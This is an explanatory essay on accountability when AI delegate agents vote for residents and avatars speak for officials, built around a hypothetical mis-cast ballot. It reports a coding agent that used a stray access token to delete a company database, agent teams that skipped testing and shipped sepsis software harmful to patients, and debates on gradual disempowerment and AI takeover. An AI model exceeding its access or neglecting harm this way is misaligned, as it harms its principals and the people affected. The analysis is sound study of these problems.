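When delegate agents vote for residents, a simple majority can still decide the outcome, but it is hard to see how each agent fills in its ballot. A shopkeeper who lost the vote on the closure could ask for a recount, though this would not show whether the ballots matched what residents wanted.

The closest experiment on losers' consent had people vote for themselves rather than through delegate agents. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) asked 181 Americans to vote on three workplace policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then told all of them that the decision had gone against them. About half had spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half saw a map of other participants, arranged by how strongly a model predicted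 they would support the policy, and could listen to them describe their experiences.

Seeing the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, among people who had not given an interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. The researchers suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so losing annoyed them more. This could be a problem for delegate agents, which usually start with an interview. Giving an interview made people feel more heard, but some who then saw no map called the process a "black box", and one suspected it was rigged.

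The researchers had set every result in advance and chosen the people on the map so that their average predicted support matched that result. The map therefore raised trust in results that no vote had produced. A council could gain residents' confidence by publishing a similar display of their agents, whether or not the agents were accurate.

Anthis and colleagues tested delegate agents, but the decisions had no effect on participants. Participants rated being represented by an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves but less satisfying, and their ratings of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of that gap. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". Better predictions alone may therefore not make people as satisfied with an agent as with speaking for themselves.

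The Collective Intelligence Project's survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries is consistent with this. Respondents were mostly under 35 and more digitally engaged than the general public. While 49.7 per cent preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them, only 3.7 per cent most wanted one to make community decisions for them. Only 9.5 per cent would be comfortable sending an AI to a meeting in their place. Yet 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. And 65.8 per cent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans. These answers concern AI in general, and people might feel differently about an agent they had trained themselves and could overrule.

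## Who answers for what a simulated person does

When a councillor breaks a promise to keep the main street open, residents can find out how she voted, ask her why and vote against her next time. Bovens describes accountability as an actor answering to a forum, which here takes five steps: someone acts, the forum learns of it, the actor explains, the forum judges the explanation, and consequences follow. When a simulated person acts instead, any of these steps can fail, even if everyone involved follows the rules.

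### A vote its principal never wanted

Suppose the council holds a binding ballot on the Saturday closure and lets delegate agents vote. Ruth runs a hardware shop on the main street and opposes the closure. When her agent interviewed her months earlier, she said she would love a quieter street, then mentioned that most of her stock arrives by van on Saturdays. The software condensed the interview into a short memory that included her wish for a quieter street but left out the deliveries. Her agent votes Yes, and the closure passes by 501 votes to 500.

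Suppose an AI agent simulating Ruth casts a ballot in her name while she is asleep. It is already unclear who acted. The council's register lists the ballot as Ruth's, and the company that operates the agent can say that the agent followed what she had told it.

Somebody also has to notice the mistake. The council sees only the total, and Ruth may never check, since few Habermolt users corrected their agents. The operator has a record of the vote, but the Yes doesn't look wrong because it fits the agent's memory. Ruth will probably find out when a barrier stops a van driver.

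If she then asks the agent for its reasons, the model will write an explanation after the fact, which may not describe what produced the vote. It might mention her love of quiet streets and add cleaner air, which she never raised. Rerunning the agent gives better evidence. If it votes Yes in 19 of 20 runs with the old memory, and No in 18 of 20 once someone restores the remark about the vans, the missing remark almost certainly explains the vote. The operator can run this test only if it kept the exact model version, instructions and memory from that night.

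The forum also needs a standard to judge by. If the operator promised that its agents would match their users four times in five, one wrong vote for Ruth doesn't break that promise, and neither would 200 wrong votes in 1,000. A human proxy who voted against her wishes could hardly defend himself by saying that most other proxies got it right.

Consequences are the hardest step to repair, because penalties work only on the people and companies behind the agent. A fine has no effect on the software, and the operator can replace a deleted agent with an identical copy. Correcting Ruth's memory file would improve the next vote but would not reopen the street.

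Avatars act in public, so their acts are easier to notice, but the officeholder can still avoid answering for them. When the mayor's avatar promises shopkeepers loading permits, the mayor can take credit if they are pleased and blame the software if they aren't. Albania's Constitutional Court made this harder for Rama when it held that Diella has no powers of its own.

### Who could have prevented it

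| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What it might have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Her own view, but not how the agent would vote | Read the memory or ask to approve the ballot | She already bears the lost trade |
| Operator | Both of her remarks, the memory and the error rate | Compare memories with full interviews, and ask her when they differ | A refund or damages, depending on the contract and the law |
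| Model developer | That its model sometimes drops details, but nothing about Ruth | Reduce such errors and publish how often they occur | Probably nothing, unless the model was defective |
| Council | The margin, and how many ballots came from agents | Require tests beforehand and a human vote after a close result | Usually no money, but councillors can lose their seats |

The operator should bear most of the responsibility for the error itself, because it had both texts and could easily have compared them. Ruth could have read her memory file in a minute, but she signed up to avoid such checks. The council knew least about her, yet it chose to let agents vote and to accept a one-vote majority. Only the council could hold a new vote.

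### The responsibility gap

Ruth has several people to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Somebody controls an ordinary machine. The manual says what it will do, so the operator answers for using it and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't work as specified.
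3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do. It has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, has information they lack, or would be pointless if someone had to check everything.
5. Society can't do without such machines.

He concluded that there is a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift to improve on average and could not have foreseen that particular wait.

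Delegate agents fit some of these premises better than others. Most language models don't change their internal weights while in use, so an operator can test the same model before a vote. The memory does change, but in Ruth's case it is ordinary text that anyone can read. The premise about supervision is stronger, because Ruth would hardly need an agent if she checked every ballot. Matthias made the same point about machines that diagnose cancer, which nobody would need if an expert were available to check every result. The last premise is the weakest, since towns decided whether to close streets long before delegate agents existed.

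The usual reply is to reject the first premise and hold that whoever deploys a machine accepts responsibility in advance. Some philosophers argue that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, so it acts under a right lent by its user, who must answer for how its actions affect others. On this view, users are responsible because they control the decision to deploy the machine, even if they don't control each act.

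This is a good answer to who should pay. An operator that expects one ballot in five to be wrong, and sells the service anyway, has chosen that risk even if it can't say which ballots will be wrong. But the reply leaves open which deployer should answer for the errors. Ruth also chose to use the agent, and she knew much less about its faults. Matthias accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers. He treated this as a separate matter, but it is probably the most important one for delegate agents.

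He noted that society shares the cost of an accident through taxes and insurance when nobody is at fault. A fund paid for by operators could compensate Ruth in the same way, but it could not compensate the other 500 opponents for losing a vote they should have won.

### What agency law and the courts supply

The law has long dealt with people who act through others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the standard American definition of agency, in which a principal agrees that an agent may act on the principal's behalf, and under the principal's control, in ways that affect the principal's legal relations. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, so if Ruth's human proxy were also working for the cafés that wanted the closure, he would have to tell her.

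Desai and Riedl think courts should not simply apply these rules to software, because it doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as people do. They treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. Programs interact through interfaces that accept only certain requests, so the council's voting system could reject any ballot outside an agent's mandate, which is more reliable than punishing the agent later. But it would have accepted Ruth's ballot, because her agent's mandate covered the traffic vote. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and want developers to include that duty when they train models to follow human values.

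Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected that defense, which matters for Ruth because her operator would surely argue that she could have checked her agent's memory.

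American law is moving in a similar direction. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that a recent California law stops defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa gives the example of PocketOS, a small software company. In April 2026, its coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database. Calling the agent "rogue" draws attention away from how it got that much access.

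It is less clear which of the people behind an agent must answer for what it does. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, the court accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. By that reasoning, Ruth's operator might be directly liable to people its agents harm.

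A ruling in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity supports the opposite view. Perplexity's agent shopped on customers' behalf through their Amazon accounts. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that a federal appeals court reversed an order against the company in August 2026, reasoning that the agent was "a tool, not a person" and that the user had accessed Amazon's servers. By analogy, Ruth cast the ballot herself. But the ruling concerned a law on access to computers, and the law firm ZwillGen points out that the court didn't decide whether a developer could be liable for its agent on other grounds.

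The responsibility gap also arises in law. Under negligence law, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether this standard is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk. Strict liability avoids the problem because the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. According to *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*, strict liability in the European Union can apply to defective AI systems that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

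None of these cases involved a vote. The claimants could point to a lost discount, a damaged reputation or a job they didn't get. Ruth might be able to prove lost trade, but the other opponents have no contract with her operator and no obvious financial loss. Liability law can make operators more careful, but it offers little to people who lose an election because someone else's agent made a mistake.

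### Responsibility inside a team of agents

The system Ruth thinks of as her agent may be several agents working together. One might interview her, another might condense the memory, and a third might cast the ballot. Each could complete its own task without anyone checking whether the ballot was right.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether teams of agents behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so staying within it meant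 missing at least half the cases.

Each team was made up of nine AI agents, a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and only 5 with the older Opus 4.1. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

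The researchers then had another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it once they knew. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to someone else. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once the researchers allowed for these three behaviours. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also covered only Anthropic's models.

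Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help on the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any of the code, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

An operator could copy this by making one agent responsible for comparing each ballot with the full interview. That agent might well have caught the missing vans. But it couldn't compensate Ruth or lose its job if it missed them, so a person at the company would still have to answer for the mistake.

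### When the forum is simulated too

Ruth can at least complain to a human. Suppose the council is tired of empty meetings and lets residents' agents question the mayor's avatar once a month. The agents then rate the mayor, and the mayor's office uses the ratings to decide which policies to keep. Before each session, staff test several versions of the avatar's explanation on simulated residents and choose the one that scores best.

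The avatar explains the closure, the agents ask questions and judge the answers, and a bad rating has consequences. These seem to be all the steps of accountability, but no resident has to hear any of the exchange, and the office can improve its rating by rewording the explanation without changing anything on the street.

Out-of-date agents would also protect the mayor. Suppose 70 per cent of residents and of their agents approve of the mayor at first, and then residents' approval falls to 40 per cent. Roughly one in eleven Habermolt users ever revised an opinion. If the same share of residents update their agents, and those residents are typical, the agents' approval falls only to about 67 per cent. Even if everyone who updated had turned against the mayor, it would still be about 61 per cent.

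No government appears to have built such a loop, although its parts exist separately. An ordinary election would break it, because people who had turned against the mayor could vote that way themselves. If their agents also cast their ballots, the mayor might never learn of their opposition.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could lose control of its institutions without anyone planning it. The paper starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

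If AI does most of this work, both kinds of influence weaken. Institutions could then drift away from what people want, and AI could act more effectively on any harmful incentives those institutions already have. The failures would reinforce one another, since companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use their money to shape the law. Eventually people might be unable to influence important outcomes or even get what they need to live.

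Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them because they don't depend on their taxes. Human officials and soldiers can also refuse an order that an AI system might carry out. A council that closes a street against residents' wishes today might face angry meetings, unpaid fines and traffic wardens who don't enforce the closure. Delegate agents could preserve the vote while these other pressures disappeared.

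*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop in a future with much more powerful AI. Institutions treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills to challenge its decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible.

Critics doubt that this would disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing scenarios depend on AI that doesn't do what people want, or end with a few humans holding most of the power. Company owners would still receive income from their companies, and leaders with truthful AI advisers would have strong reasons to avoid their own downfall. The author guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power, although AI does what people want, are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or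 a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but ordinary voters would lose their influence in any of these scenarios.

The same author suggests that giving everyone an AI that actively represents their political interests could fix many oversight problems. This resembles the argument for delegate agents, and it works only if the agents are faithful and their owners keep them up to date. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that an AI won't create new wisdom by satisfying the preferences of people who lack it. If residents prefer not to think about how the town is run, faithful agents could help them avoid it.

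Another commenter there thought it more likely that a few humans, or plainly misaligned AI systems, would gain most of the power. A co-author replied that gradual disempowerment matters partly because it makes an outright AI takeover more likely. The commenter was still not convinced and asked for one concrete story, plausible at every step, in which AI systems end up in charge instead of shareholders or dictators.

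In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise, protest and change their minds about new technology, and any of these can slow or reverse a trend. The cases so far support him to some extent. Arbitrum's delegates objected to Event Horizon's agents, and Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that society could deal with the problem as it emerges. But people must notice a problem before they can resist it or deal with it, and a government that measured public opinion by asking agents would be slow to see that anything was wrong.

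### What a catastrophe would require

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A bad vote in one town falls far short of this. Permanent disempowerment would require agents to make binding decisions across much of government while their principals stopped checking them. States would also have to stop depending on people's work, taxes and cooperation. And whoever controlled the agents, or the agents themselves, would have to be able to prevent anyone from removing them.

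There is some evidence that people don't check their agents, but most of it comes from settings where little was at stake. Binding decisions by agents remain rare and confined to small organisations. States still depend heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, so a large and lasting fall in that share would be an important warning. There is no evidence so far that institutions can't remove their agents. Arbitrum, for example, took back Event Horizon's voting power simply by letting the grant expire.

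Research on everyday chatbot use doesn't settle the matter either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how conversations with language models can disempower users, but treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem. It expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams increasingly produced work that reflected values people don't hold, and still outperformed humans working alone, the argument about gradual disempowerment would become more plausible.

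### Repairing each step

Each ballot or promise should have a named human who answers for it, and that person must be able to prevent mistakes. Naming only Ruth would make her answer for software she can't inspect. The register should also name a manager at the operator who answers for how the agents work, and a council official who answers for the decision to count their votes. An avatar's page should name the officeholder for whom the avatar can make promises.

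Public logs would help people notice mistakes, but a log of individual ballots would destroy ballot secrecy. The council could instead publish how many ballots came from agents, which models the agents used and how old their memories were. The operator would keep a sealed copy of each agent so that an independent examiner could rerun it after a complaint, as in Ruth's case.

Mandates should cover named subjects, expire after a fixed time and be easy to cancel. Cancelling a mandate usually prevents only future mistakes, but if agents had to submit their votes a week before the count, principals who read their messages could still change those votes.

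To judge an agent service, the council needs to know whether its mistakes favour one side. Suppose the street closure wins 52 per cent of a large vote cast entirely by agents. Auditors ask 400 randomly chosen principals how they would vote, before showing them what their agents did. In 48 cases the agent voted Yes but the person wanted No, and in 32 cases the reverse was true. The agents are 80 per cent accurate, as promised, but they overstated support by 16 votes in 400, or 4 percentage points. True support is probably between 44 and 52 per cent, so the agents' result isn't good enough to close the street, even though the audit can't show which side should have won.

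Residents should then cast their own votes. A council could require this whenever the margin is smaller than the audit's uncertainty, and for any decision that is hard to reverse, such as selling a park. Voting directly is the only remedy here that also breaks the loop of simulated officials and simulated voters. It takes time, and turnout may be low, but residents would know that people had made the decision.

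Seth Lazar favours agents that strengthen citizens without replacing them. Some would act as "cognitive prosthetics", helping people find reliable information and act on their considered goals. Others would protect people from surveillance and manipulation, help them assert their rights, or give a voice to community groups that lack staff. He would not let agents take over the work of including people, forming a shared agenda or making collective decisions. An agent that spoke for an excluded minority, for example, could leave that minority as excluded as before.

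Each of these proposals would fix a different step. An information agent could have told Ruth about the ballot and asked about her deliveries. A shield could warn her if the mayor's avatar was adjusting its message to her fears, and an advocate could help her demand the operator's records. All three would have to be loyal to her, which is doubtful if the company running them earns more by serving the other side. Advocates could also send the council so many complaints that it used its own agent to answer them. The council could limit that risk by having an official read a random sample of complaints each month and phone the residents who sent them.
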